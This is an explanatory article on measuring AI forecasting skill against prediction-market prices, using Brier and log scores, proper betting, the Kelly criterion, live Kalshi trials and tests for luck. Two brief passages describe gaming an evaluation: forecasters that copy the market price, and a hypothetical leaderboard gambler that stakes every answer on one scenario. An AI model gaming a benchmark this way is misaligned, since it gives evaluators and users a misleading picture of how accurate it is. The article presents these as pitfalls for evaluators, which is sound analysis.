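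Good Judgment also complains that the July announcement didn't mention copying. Dominus found that 67% of the forecasts in one anonymous top-30 submission were within half a percentage point of the market price. That is suspicious but not conclusive, because half of all market questions are priced within 5 points of 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters would often agree with the market. Copying can't fully explain Cassi's result, since even someone who copied the price on the due date would have scored only 72.3. But Cassi's system could have started from the price and adjusted it, as the superforecasters were free to do. One of them wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

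A *Financial Times* test that Good Judgment describes shows how an AI can match the market's accuracy by following the market. The newspaper backtested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024 and found it about as accurate as the market. The system's explanation for one forecast included that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut in September 2025 at 100% before the decision, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but this is a single decision, chosen by a firm that sells superforecasts.

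A new set of human forecasts would settle some of this. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. In November, Alexander still cited the July announcement as evidence that AI had caught up on ForecastBench.

### What the AI adds to the price

None of these scores measures whether an AI's forecast contains information that traders lack. In the earlier example with two independent clues, the AI was less accurate than the market, but a person who combined its forecast with the price could forecast more accurately than either. A direct test is whether the forecast and the price together predict better than the price alone.

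The simplest combination is a weighted average, with weight *w* on the AI's forecast and 1 − *w* on the price. Let *A* and *M* be the Brier scores of the AI and the market, and let *D* be the average squared difference between the AI's forecast and the price. Expanding the squares gives

combined Brier score = *wA* + (1 − *w*)*M* − *w*(1 − *w*)*D*.

Disagreement lowers the combined score, for the same reason that a crowd beats its average member. If *w* is small, the combination beats the market whenever *D* exceeds *A* − *M*, the amount by which the AI trails. An AI can't pass this test by disagreeing at random. If it adds random noise to the price, its own Brier score should worsen by as much as *D* grows, so *D* and *A* − *M* stay equal. The combination improves on the market only if the AI's disagreements tend to move the forecast toward what actually happens.

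Alur and colleagues ran a test like this on the AIA Forecaster, which they built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. Ten AI agents search the news and forecast each question independently. A supervisor agent looks for points where they disagree, runs more searches and revises their average if it is confident in the change. Platt scaling then moves the forecast away from 50%, because the language models' forecasts tended to be too close to it.

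They tested the system on 322 fairly active prediction markets that resolved in April and May 2025, with forecasts at five dates for each market. The AI had no access to the prices. Its Brier score was 0.126 and the market's was 0.111, which gives the AI a skill score of about −0.14. But a weighted average of the two forecasts scored 0.106, better than either alone. The best weights were 0.33 on the AI and 0.67 on the market, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.47 for the AI's weight. With these figures, the formula gives a *D* of about 0.04, well above the 0.015 by which the AI trailed. The AI typically differed from the market by around 20 percentage points, and enough of that difference was useful to improve the combined forecast.

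This is good evidence that an AI can add information without being more accurate than the market, but it comes from a backtest, and the team estimates that about 1.65% of the search results contained information from after the forecast date. The five forecasts on each market also share one outcome, so the 1,610 forecasts provide much less evidence than 1,610 independent forecasts would.

The choice of market also affects the result. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the AIA Forecaster beat the market price even without seeing it, scoring 0.085 against 0.096. With the price in its prompt, it scored 0.075. Averaging that forecast with the price slightly worsened the score to 0.079.

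On the full set of 498 ForecastBench questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, a difference that was not statistically significant. This was also a backtest. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that the system's only live test covered 64 markets and did not include superforecasters. In that test, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but the sample was too small to tell them apart.

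### Measuring added information by log-likelihood

A weighted average can't produce a forecast more extreme than both of its ingredients, which is sometimes the right answer. In the two-clue example, a price of 80% and an AI forecast of 67% together justified 89%. Logistic regression allows this by working with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of yes divided by the chance of no:

log-odds of yes = *a* + *b* × (log-odds of the price) + *c* × (log-odds of the AI's forecast).

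An analyst chooses *a*, *b* and *c* to fit the outcomes as well as possible, then fits the equation again without the AI's forecast. The information the AI adds is the difference in average log score between the two fits, measured in nats. In the two-clue example, it is 0.036 nats per question. After 100 questions, the outcomes would typically be about 38 times as likely under the combined forecasts as under the price alone. An AI that copies the price adds no information, even if its Brier score is very good.

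*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* applied this method to about 371,000 AI forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench, held from July 2024 to May 2026. The language models added about 0.001 nats per question on average. At that rate, the outcomes of 100 questions would be only about 1.1 times as likely under the combined forecasts as under the market price alone. Newer models did no better than older ones. When the institute put the price in the prompt, Brier scores improved for all 17 models the preprint compared, but the added information stayed close to zero.

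These estimates depend on a correction, because adding even a useless forecast to the regression always improves its fit to past outcomes a little. With *N* questions, the expected improvement from luck is about 1/(2*N*) nats, or 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.01 for 50. The 50-question figure is much more than the models' whole contribution. Subtracting the expected improvement reduced the language models' average contribution from 0.0046 to 0.0012 nats. In a separate check on the July 2024 round, the preprint fitted the regression on half the questions and measured the gain on the other half, which was again about zero.

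For superforecasters, the preprint reports about 0.09 nats, roughly 75 times as much. This estimate comes from only 23 people, who each answered about 28 of the 56 questions in one round. The correction is only approximate in samples that small, and there were too few human forecasts to check it on held-out questions. On the same 56 questions, superforecasters added 0.087 nats more than AI models, but the 95% interval ran from 0.004 to 0.177, so their advantage could be large or almost zero. Vaticinus Research also develops forecasting systems, so it isn't a disinterested judge of other people's.

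The superforecasters may also have had newer information than the traders who set the price. The preprint gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on their questions, much worse than the 0.100 that Dominus calculated for almost the same questions from prices on the due date. This is probably because the preprint used the older price shown to forecasters. If so, superforecasters could use about ten days of news that the price did not reflect, while a language model without a search tool could not. Some of the 0.09 nats would then come from reading the news rather than from better judgement than the traders'.

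The result for AI mostly concerns language models with fairly simple prompts, whereas the AIA Forecaster runs its own searches. The preprint found a somewhat higher average, 0.004 nats, for systems submitted by outside teams, many of which do research or use tools. That advantage almost vanished without the single best round, so it is weak evidence that searching helps an AI add information. Alur and colleagues' backtest is stronger evidence, because their system improved on the prices of active markets.

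Added information is also hard to measure for a single forecaster. The preprint split each round's questions in half at random and ranked the AI entries separately on each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.87 when based on Brier score, but a correlation of only 0.09 when based on added information. A round has roughly 40 to 250 resolved market questions, which is enough to show whether a large group of models adds anything to the price, but too few to show which model adds the most.

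## Does trading profit show that the AI is more accurate?

In one kind of prediction market, a trader's profit equals the difference between its accuracy score and that of the prices it trades against, so a trader that makes money on average is more accurate than those prices. On Kalshi and Polymarket, however, an AI can make money on average even if it is less accurate than the market price.

### A market that pays the score gap

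In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), Hanson proposed a "market scoring rule". A sponsor posts a starting probability, and anyone can replace the current probability with their own at any time. When the question resolves, each trader receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the forecast they replaced, or pays the difference if the result is negative. Because each trader covers the score owed to the previous one, the sponsor pays only the difference between the final forecast's score and the starting one's.

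Suppose such a market puts the chance of a Fed cut at 50%, an AI moves it to 70%, and the market pays $1 per point of Brier score. With the Brier scores from the earlier Fed example, the AI gains 16 cents if the Fed cuts (0.25 − 0.09) and loses 24 cents if it does not (0.49 − 0.25).

The market can use the log score instead. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives the payment as *b* × log(new probability ÷ old probability), where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. The sponsor sets the stakes by choosing *b*. With *b* at $1, the AI would gain 34 cents or lose 51 cents. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, favours this version because a bet on event A given event B leaves the probability of B unchanged.

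Moving the probability is the same as buying contracts. Under the Brier version, the AI gains 16 cents or loses 24 cents, just as it would if it bought 0.4 of a $1 contract at 60 cents per contract. That is the average price the AI pays, because the price rises from 50 to 70 cents as it buys. The market scoring rule is thus an automated seller that raises its price with every small purchase.

### Why the same bet earns more on an exchange

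Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, which match buyers with people who have offered to sell at a stated price. If enough contracts are on offer at 50 cents, the AI can buy all 0.4 of a contract at that price instead of paying 60 cents on average. This saves it 4 cents whether or not the Fed cuts rates.

In general, let *p* be the AI's forecast, *q* the price, and *o* the outcome (1 or 0). The AI buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts, or sells them if the number is negative. At a fixed price, its profit is

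2(*p* − *q*)(*o* − *q*).

The score gap, (*q* − *o*)² − (*p* − *o*)², rearranges to

2(*p* − *q*)(*o* − (*p* + *q*)/2).

This is the profit from the same purchase at the midpoint between the price and the forecast, which is what Hanson's market charges. Subtracting one expression from the other leaves (*p* − *q*)², so

profit = score gap + (*p* − *q*)².

The extra term is never negative, and it grows with the gap between the AI's forecast and the market price, no matter how wrong the AI is. For example, if the AI forecasts 90%, the price is 50 cents and the true chance is 60%, the AI buys 0.8 of a contract.

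| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average at a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market's Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| AI's Brier score | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Score gap | +0.24 | −0.56 | −0.08 |
| Disagreement term, (*p* − *q*)² | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Profit | +$0.40 | −$0.40 | +$0.08 |

The AI's forecast is much worse than the market's, but the AI still makes money on average because it pays 50 cents for something worth 60. It profits on average whenever the true chance is on its side of the price, which here means above 50%. Its Brier score is better than the market's on average only if the true chance is closer to its forecast than to the price, which means above the midpoint of 70%. If the true chance is between 50% and 70%, the AI makes money while being less accurate than the market.

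A loss can therefore be more informative than a profit. If the AI bets 2(*p* − *q*) contracts at the quoted prices and loses money before fees, its Brier score on those questions must be worse than the market's. If it makes money, its score could be better or worse than the market's.

Profit can also rank two forecasters in the wrong order. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, give an example in which a contract costs 50 cents and the event has a true chance of 60%. A forecaster who says 45% has a better expected Brier score than one who says 90% (0.2625 against 0.33, where lower is better). But the first bets against the event and loses 10 cents a contract on average, while the second bets on it and gains 10 cents.

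Hubáček and Šír (2020) prove in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* that a model with worse estimates than the market can make systematic profits if its errors are sufficiently unrelated to the market's. They attribute this to an advantage that traders have over whoever sets the prices. The price-setter loses money if a price is wrong in either direction, whereas the trader only has to choose the right side. They also recommend training models to be less correlated with the market, instead of only training them to be accurate. A company that followed this advice could make its AI more profitable but less accurate.

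The average profit from betting 2(*p* − *q*) contracts is *M* − *A* + *D*, where, as before, *A* and *M* are the average Brier scores of the AI and the market, and *D* is the average squared difference between their forecasts. This profit is positive when *D* is larger than *A* − *M*. Under the same condition, averaging the price with the AI's forecast improves on the market's Brier score if the AI's forecast gets a small enough weight. A profit from this betting rule is therefore good evidence that the AI's forecasts can improve on the price when combined with it, even if they are worse on their own.

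In the AIA Forecaster's backtest on active markets, for example, *D* exceeded *A* − *M* by about 0.025, so the system would have made about 2.5 cents per forecast before fees if it could have traded at the recorded prices.

### How much to bet

Profit depends on the size of the bets as well as on the forecasts. In the earlier example with two independent clues, the AI broke even when it bet on its own estimate and always traded one contract. If it trades 2(*p* − *q*) contracts instead, it earns about 3.6 cents per question with the same forecasts. It disagrees most with the price when its clue contradicts the traders' clue, so it now places its largest bets on the questions where it makes money.

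In July 2026, a group of researchers published a general version of the profit identity, which covers any proper scoring rule and questions with more than two outcomes. They call their betting rule "proper betting". For the Brier score, it means buying contracts in proportion to *p* − *q*, and for the log score, in proportion to log *p* − log *q*. The expected profit is then

score gap + disagreement term − liquidity loss.

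The disagreement term is (*p* − *q*)² for the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, and a similar measure of distance, called a Bregman divergence, for other scores. The liquidity loss is the extra money the AI pays because its own buying raises the price. In the 90% example, the AI's whole profit disappears if its buying raises its average price from 50 to 60 cents. In Hanson's market, the liquidity loss always equals the disagreement term, so they cancel, leaving only the score gap. On an exchange, a small bet may hardly move the price, while a large one can use up all the cheap contracts.

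The theorem guarantees that a forecaster who is more accurate than the market makes money on average, as long as the liquidity loss is no larger than the disagreement term. Proper betting is provably the only rule with this guarantee, apart from trivial variations such as doubling every bet or buying one extra contract on every outcome, which costs $1 and always pays $1. Under any other rule, some forecaster who is more accurate than the market will lose money on average.

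On a single yes-or-no question, this uniqueness result says little, because any bet on the correct side of the price has a positive expected profit. It matters more when there are at least three outcomes, such as an election with three candidates:

| | Candidate X | Candidate Y | Candidate Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| AI's forecast | 42% | 20% | 38% |
| True chance | 28% | 5% | 67% |

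The AI is more accurate overall, with squared errors that add up to 0.126 against the market's 0.136. A trader who bets only on the AI's largest disagreement with the market buys X at 30 cents and loses 2 cents a contract on average. A trader who bets properly also buys X, but bets against Y too, because the AI has spotted a large mistake in Y's price. This trader earns about 3.4 cents on average.

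The Kelly criterion is a rule for growing money over many bets. When the AI's forecast *p* is above the market price *q*, an AI following the rule stakes a fraction (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of its money on yes. Its money is then multiplied by *p*/*q* if the event happens and by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) if it does not. The logarithm of this multiple equals the AI's log score minus the market's, so the AI's money grows in the long run only if its log score is better than the market's.

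The log score and the Kelly criterion both penalize overconfidence much more than the Brier score does. Suppose an AI gives 99.99% to events that happen 90% of the time and whose contracts cost 50 cents. Its Brier score is about 0.10, far better than the market's 0.25. But under the Kelly criterion, it would stake 99.98% of its money each time, so nine wins and one loss would turn $1,000 into about $102. Proper betting under the Brier score would buy about one contract each time and make $4 from the same ten outcomes.

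### Simulated trades with real forecasts

The researchers tested these rules on 94,453 forecasts by 18 language models for events on Kalshi and Polymarket. Each model had forecasts for at least 600 resolved events. They simulated trades at the recorded buying and selling prices, assuming the trades would not move those prices. The returns below are percentages of the money staked, and some come from subtracting the reported differences between betting rules.

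| Model | Score gap | Proper betting (Brier) | Equal bet on every market | Largest disagreement per question | Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.0076 | +39% | +9% | +9% | −100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | +29% | +2% | −19% | −100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 | +27% | +4% | −13% | +1,247% |
| GPT-5.5, one prompt variant | −0.0059 | +17% | +4% | −4% | −100% |

The returns look large next to the score gaps because proper betting stakes very little when the forecast is close to the price. Most of the profit came from the disagreement term. Of Gemini's 38.9% return, the score gap contributed 11.7 percentage points and disagreement 27.2. For GPT-5.5, the score gap subtracted 15.4 points and disagreement added 32.2, leaving a return of 16.8% (95% interval 2.3% to 33.3%). This profit is evidence that GPT-5.5's forecasts were useful for trading, but not that they were more accurate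 than the price.

The choice of betting rule often mattered more than the choice of model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both more accurate than the market, with almost the same score gap, but under the Kelly criterion Claude Fable 5 lost everything and GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its money more than thirteenfold. The uncertainty interval for that comparison was enormous, so GPT-5.6 Sol's gain is not evidence of special skill. Betting only on the largest disagreements with the market lost money for both models.

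The researchers also created four artificial forecasters with identical Brier scores, which differed in the size of their disagreements with the market and in how often the large ones paid off. Proper betting returned between 38% and 49% when all four were slightly more accurate than the market, and lost between 30% and 77% when all four were slightly less accurate. Differences in profit between two AI systems are therefore poor evidence about which is more accurate, even when both use the same betting rule.

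Good calibration didn't guarantee profit either. In a separate analysis of older models, a group that included GPT-5.2 had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024, compared with 0.082 for a group that included DeepSeek R1. The better-calibrated group was also more accurate, but it lost an average of 8.6% of its stakes, while the other group lost 7.2%. The difference in losses is small compared with their standard errors, but the better forecasts did not bring a noticeably better return.

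A simulation that ignores price impact can make some profits look easier to earn than they would be. In January 2026, Gemini 3 put the chance of more than two inches of rain in Dallas that month at 22%, when the price was 98 cents. Less than half an inch had fallen by 23 January, and the forecast was for less than an inch more. The price was also higher for more than three inches than for more than two, even though more than three inches can't be more likely. The simulation bought "no" at 5 cents and made a 1,900% return. Gemini's reasoning was sound, but a price that is so obviously wrong may be available for only a handful of contracts.

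A few trades like this can greatly affect the total. The two most accurate of the older models, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, won only 2.9% of the bets on which they disagreed with the market by at least 90 percentage points. Those bets still returned 76%, because the few that won paid so much.

One of the researchers works at Kalshi, which benefits if people believe that good forecasters can make money there. This doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason for some caution about the simulated returns until someone reproduces them with realistic trading costs. Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, built a simulator for this purpose, which replays Kalshi's order books and charges fees. In their four test episodes, trading costs could make active trading lose money, while a rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average, without forecasting the event, remained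 competitive in volatile markets.

### How an AI in Prophet Arena can beat the market's score and lose money

Prophet Arena is an AI forecasting benchmark that uses questions from Kalshi. Yang and colleagues gave 23 language models and variants the same news and market prices for 1,367 events, which contained 72,136 yes-or-no markets. They scored the forecasts and calculated an "average return" from simulated bets.

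The average return is the amount a simulated trader gets back per dollar when it bets $1 on every market. The trader buys whichever side, yes or no, has the higher ratio of the AI's probability to the market price, and it buys yes if the ratios are equal. A winning $1 bet returns 1 divided by the price, so a winning bet at 25 cents returns $4, and a losing bet returns nothing. An average return of 1 means the trader breaks even.

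GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had a Brier score of 0.184, better than the market's 0.187, but its average return was 0.943, a loss of almost 6 cents per dollar. The only other entry to beat the market's Brier score was GPT-5 at a different reasoning setting, which also scored 0.187 after rounding. Both leads were small compared with the uncertainty in each score. No model broke even, and using the market's own probabilities as the forecast returned 0.899.

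An AI can lose money despite a better score partly because of how this betting rule sizes its bets. A dollar buys 20 contracts at 5 cents but only two at 50 cents, so tiny errors on long shots can be expensive. Here is an example with two questions:

| | Long shot | Even question |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 5% | 50% |
| AI's forecast | 6% | 60% |
| True chance | 4% | 56% |
| Expected score gap | −0.0003 | +0.0020 |
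| Expected return on $1 | $0.80 | $1.12 |

The AI has the better average Brier score because its error on the long shot is tiny. But it loses 20 cents on the long shot and gains only 12 cents on the even question, so its average return is 0.96. With proper betting, it would spend a tenth of a cent on the long shot and 10 cents on the even question, and would make a profit of about 12% on the same forecasts.

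The rule also forces the trader to bet when neither side is worth buying. The prices of yes and no usually add up to more than $1. If each costs 52 cents, an AI that correctly forecasts 51% is more accurate than a market probability of 50%, but it will lose money on average whichever side it buys.

Accuracy and average return gave very different rankings. GPT-4o was sixteenth by Brier score and second by return, while Claude Opus 4.1 was tenth by Brier score and first by return. Both returns had margins of error of about 10 cents per dollar, so luck may explain much of the difference between the rankings. Even so, average return was a poor guide to which models were more accurate.

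### Trading with real money

The proper-betting researchers also ran a live trial on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. They gave Gemini 3 Pro $200 and access to Google Search, and it updated its forecasts every two hours. It made 1,605 forecasts and completed 236 orders in 129 markets. The account ended at $360.67, an 80% return after $26.31 in fees.

The return falls to 24% without the three best and three worst trades, so a few successes produced most of the profit. The researchers attribute about nine-tenths of the return to the score gap and the rest to disagreement, but with so few large wins this split could easily have been different. They say they ran the trial to test whether proper betting could work with real fees, gaps between buying and selling prices, and orders that often go unfilled, not to establish a reliable trading advantage. The trial is decent evidence that it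 can work, at least with $200.

The researchers did not let the AI trade contracts on whether someone would mention a particular word, because language models had done badly on them. The AI adjusted its holdings as prices changed, so some of its profit came from selling before questions resolved.

One of Gemini's trades was on whether the US president would sign any executive orders from 19 to 25 April. The price of yes was 66 cents, but Gemini put the chance at 31%. It had noticed that an order in the news dated from 18 April, one day too early to count, and it suspected that traders had overlooked this. The president signed no orders that week, and Gemini made $19.23. Its advantage came from reading the contract's dates carefully, which is useful but is little evidence of how well it can predict what a president will do.

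Other live trading has gone much worse. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from January to March. All six lost money, with returns between −16.0% and −30.8%. They included a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, closely related to the model that made 80% on the same exchange a few weeks later. The markets, instructions, betting rules and luck all differed, so we can infer very little about Gemini's accuracy from the two results.

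Zhang and colleagues designed their benchmark on the principle that "profitable trading requires accurate prediction", but their own results show that profit depends on much more than accuracy. From 9 February, the same six models also traded on Polymarket, where they lost 1.1% on average, compared with 22.6% on Kalshi over the full period. On Kalshi they had to choose from 29 series of markets, while on Polymarket they could search the whole exchange. It's unlikely that the models were much better forecasters on Polymarket than on Kalshi.

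The share of winning trades is no better a measure of accuracy. An experimental version of xAI's Grok won 71.4% of its settled bets on Polymarket, the highest rate in the study. But a trader who buys the same number of contracts in each trade, at an average price of 75 cents, needs to win 75% of the time to break even.

Profits can also come from an exchange's rules rather than better forecasting, as *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found for some election trades. To judge accuracy from a trading record, an evaluator needs the AI's forecast and the market price at the time of each trade, and can then calculate the difference between their accuracy scores directly. The founder who reported turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi may well have an excellent AI, but the profit alone doesn't show whether its probabilities were more accurate than the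 market's.

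## How much profit is needed to rule out luck?

If market prices are exactly right, no betting strategy makes money on average. A bettor can still get lucky, but large gains are rare, and there is a mathematical limit on how often they happen. Trading at the market price is therefore a statistical test of whether the price is right.

### Why large gains are rare when prices are right

Suppose an AI forecasts 70%, the price is 50 cents, and the AI sizes its bet by the Kelly criterion. It ends up with 1.4 times its money (*p*/*q*) if the event happens and 0.6 times its money ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) if it does not. If the real chance is 50%, those two results average exactly 1. The same is true of any forecast *p*, as long as the price *q* is the true chance:

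*q* × *p*/*q* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

The AI's expected wealth therefore stays at its starting value, however many bets it makes. Suppose it had a 10% chance of turning $1 into $20 at some point. If it stopped betting as soon as it got there, it would have at least $2 on average, but its expected wealth must stay at $1. So the chance of ever reaching 20 times the stake is at most 1 in 20, and the chance of ever reaching 1,000 times is at most 1 in 1,000. This is Ville's inequality (1939). It applies to every betting strategy, not only Kelly's, and trading fees make large gains even less likely.

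In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, Shafer (2019) proposes replacing *p*-values with the multiple by which a bettor increases the money at risk. A multiple of 5 may deserve some attention, and many people would consider a multiple of 100 or 1,000 conclusive evidence. For a Kelly bettor, this multiple is also the likelihood ratio from earlier sections, which is the probability of the outcomes under the AI's forecasts divided by their probability under the prices.

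The bettor has to place each bet before seeing the outcome, but doesn't need a plan for the whole series. According to *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026), the bettor can change strategy at any time, provided that each bet risks only the money left after the previous ones. A developer could replace the AI model halfway through without invalidating the test.

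The ban on betting more than one has is essential. *Testing by Betting while Borrowing and Bargaining* (2024) describes it as a bedrock of the standard theory. Someone with $1 and unlimited credit could bet $19 on a fair coin and double the bet after every loss. The first win would leave them with $20 and is practically certain to come eventually, so reaching $20 would not be evidence of skill.

### What a twentyfold gain is evidence against

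The hypothesis under test is that every time the AI traded, the price was the true chance of the event given everything the AI knew. A twentyfold gain is evidence that the AI was on the right side of the price at least some of the time. By the profit identity above, being on the right side doesn't make the AI more accurate than the price.

For example, suppose the price is always 50%, the true chance is always 70% and the AI always forecasts 90%. Its average log score is worse than the market's, so it will lose money in the long run. But its chance of winning its first six bets is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, and it would then have 34 times its starting money and pass this test.

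An evaluator can test accuracy itself with the method in Choe and Ramdas's *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021), which uses the differences between two forecasters' Brier scores and makes no assumptions about how outcomes are generated. It tests the hypothesis that one forecaster is no better than the other on average. Some earlier tests used the hypothesis that the forecaster is never better on any question, which is much easier to reject. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on the other six days. A powerful test would correctly reject "never better", and a careless reader might conclude that this forecaster is better overall.

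One test of the method compared Las Vegas betting odds with forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight on 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The Vegas odds were more accurate on average, but the evidence for this became clear only after about 10,000 games.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose every contract costs 50 cents and the AI knows the true chance. If that chance is 60%, the logarithm of its wealth grows by an average of 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.020 per question. A twentyfold gain requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, so it takes about 150 questions on average.

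| True chance, and AI's forecast | Growth in log wealth per question | Questions for a twentyfold gain | Questions for a paired Brier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0201 | 150 | 590 |
| 55% | 0.0050 | 600 | 2,450 |
| 52% | 0.0008 | 3,700 | 15,400 |

Halving the AI's advantage roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. The figures for a twentyfold gain are averages, so in the 60% case the AI would need roughly 220 questions to have an 80% chance of reaching that gain.

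The last column is for an ordinary paired test of whether the average score gap is above zero. At 60%, the score gap averages 0.01 and has a standard deviation of 0.098, nearly ten times as large. With about 590 independent questions, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the AI's advantage, and a 5% risk of a false positive if the two are equally accurate.

The Brier test needs more questions mainly because it tests a stronger claim. An AI that says 60% when the price is 50% is more accurate than the price only if the true chance is above 55%. The Brier test therefore has to distinguish 60% from 55%, while the betting test only has to distinguish 60% from 50%. Evaluators who want to show that the AI is more accurate can't save questions by switching to the betting test, because it doesn't test that claim.

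The ordinary test also requires the evaluator to fix the number of questions in advance. Someone who checks the result after every question and stops when it looks good will get far more than 5% false positives. Ville's inequality allows for this because it limits the chance of *ever* reaching a twentyfold gain. Reaching that gain therefore still counts if the bettor stops there or later loses the money.

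### When many questions depend on one event

All these figures are for questions whose outcomes are independent. If questions come in groups of ten, and the score gaps within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the Brier test needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many questions, or about 2,200 instead of 590.

A forecaster can exploit correlation between questions by betting everything on one scenario. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical AI in September 2024 that has to forecast American politics in 2025. An honest forecaster would average over the two possible election winners, but one trying to top the leaderboard would pick a winner and answer every question as if that result were certain.

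They illustrate this with a hidden coin toss. If it comes up heads, every question has a two-thirds chance of yes, and if tails, a one-third chance. The honest forecast for each question is 50%.

| Average log score per question | Hidden coin is heads | Hidden coin is tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always says 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always says 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

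The honest forecaster has the best score on average but is never expected to come first, because one of the gamblers always does better. The winner on a leaderboard with many entrants is therefore likely to have gambled and been right. Paleka and colleagues quote a winner of a 2022 forecasting contest who admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. It's unclear whether current AI systems do anything similar, since their answers to related questions are often inconsistent.

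The same gamble can also ruin a betting test if the evaluator multiplies scores from questions that were open at the same time. Suppose 100 of these questions are open at once at 50 cents, and the AI gives 67% on all of them. If the hidden coin comes up heads, multiplying the 100 values of *p*/*q* or (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) typically gives a gain of nearly 300-fold. That looks decisive, but it happens about half the time with no skill at all. A real trader couldn't have made that gain, because the Kelly criterion would have required staking a third of its money on each of the 100 contracts simultaneously. If it had put 1% on each, it would have gained about 33%. An actual account balance is therefore safer evidence than a product of separate scores, because a trader can't stake the same dollar on two contracts at once.

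*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* examined active election traders who bet mostly on one side. The prices they paid implied that they would win 51.0% of their positions, and they won 59.6%. If the positions had been independent, this would have been 25.8 standard errors above expectation, where 2 is usually considered significant. But they had mostly backed the side that won, and one election isn't enough to distinguish that from luck. The Free Press mentions a French investor who made $85 million by betting that Donald Trump would beat Kamala Harris, a huge profit based on very few independent observations.

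The way an analyst groups related contracts can turn a loss into a profit. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that buying long shots on Polymarket lost money when every contract counted equally, but that the same purchases made money when contracts were grouped by event and every event counted equally.

The best protection against luck is to test the AI over several separate periods. Paleka and colleagues point out that the forecasting dates have to change as well as the resolution dates, because otherwise two sets of questions could both depend on the same election. A forecaster who bets everything on one coin toss per period has a 50% chance of making a profit in a single period, but only about a 3% chance of doing so in each of five unrelated periods.

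### When only the winners report

Ville's inequality limits the luck of one bettor chosen in advance. With enough bettors, somebody will do very well by luck. The Currency carried a *Wall Street Journal* story about a former line cook in Detroit who at one point had turned about $2,000 into $41,000 on Kalshi, partly with a sports strategy he had developed with AI. The *Journal* reviewed his account records, so the roughly twentyfold gain seems to be real. But if a million people bet against fair prices, as many as 50,000 of them could achieve a twentyfold gain by luck.

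As a simple correction, Shafer suggests counting everybody's stakes. A scientist might test 20 chemicals, betting $1 on each, and lose every bet until the last one pays $20. That bet returned 20 times its stake, but the scientist staked $20 in total and broke even. Dominus's correction for 527 ForecastBench entries served the same purpose.

Many traders lose money, but they are less likely to become news stories. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* (November 2026) reported that the top 1% of accounts made 91% of the profits from midterm bets. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) gives the losses on Kalshi in its title. Concentrated profits alone are not evidence of skill, because luck also concentrates money when people make large bets.

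*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes a study in which Gomez-Cram and colleagues tried to separate skill from luck across Polymarket, using data on 1.72 million accounts. For each account that had traded on at least ten events, they kept the stakes, prices and timing but randomly chose whether the account bought or sold. They repeated this 10,000 times, switching all of an account's bets on one event together so that related contracts did not count as separate successes. They called an account skilled if its real profit was in the top 5% of its simulated profits.

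By this standard, 3.14% of all accounts were skilled winners and 29% were lucky winners. A large profit alone is a poor sign of skill. According to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket*, only 12% of the most profitable accounts counted as skilled, and about 60% of the lucky ones later started losing.

With a 5% threshold, some of the accounts classed as "skilled" must have been lucky. Checking the same accounts on other events gives better evidence. When Gomez-Cram and colleagues did this, 44% of the skilled accounts qualified again, compared with roughly 10% in studies of mutual funds. But they chose the second set of events at random rather than from a later period, so an account with one lucky theory about politics could have benefited in both sets.

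*Whether Is Not When* (2026) did test accounts on a later period, and found less skill. It examined 13,241 Polymarket accounts that had bet on when events would happen. Luck alone should make about 5% of them look significantly profitable at the 5% level, and 7.8% did. The paper estimates that only 1.4% to 3.8% had real skill at timing, and that almost none had skill at predicting whether the events would happen. Of the accounts that did well in the earlier half of the data, 22.5% were still significantly profitable in the later half, compared with 9.0% of the others. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues also found that Polymarket traders' monthly results were modestly persistent, but warned that sample selection might explain the persistence.

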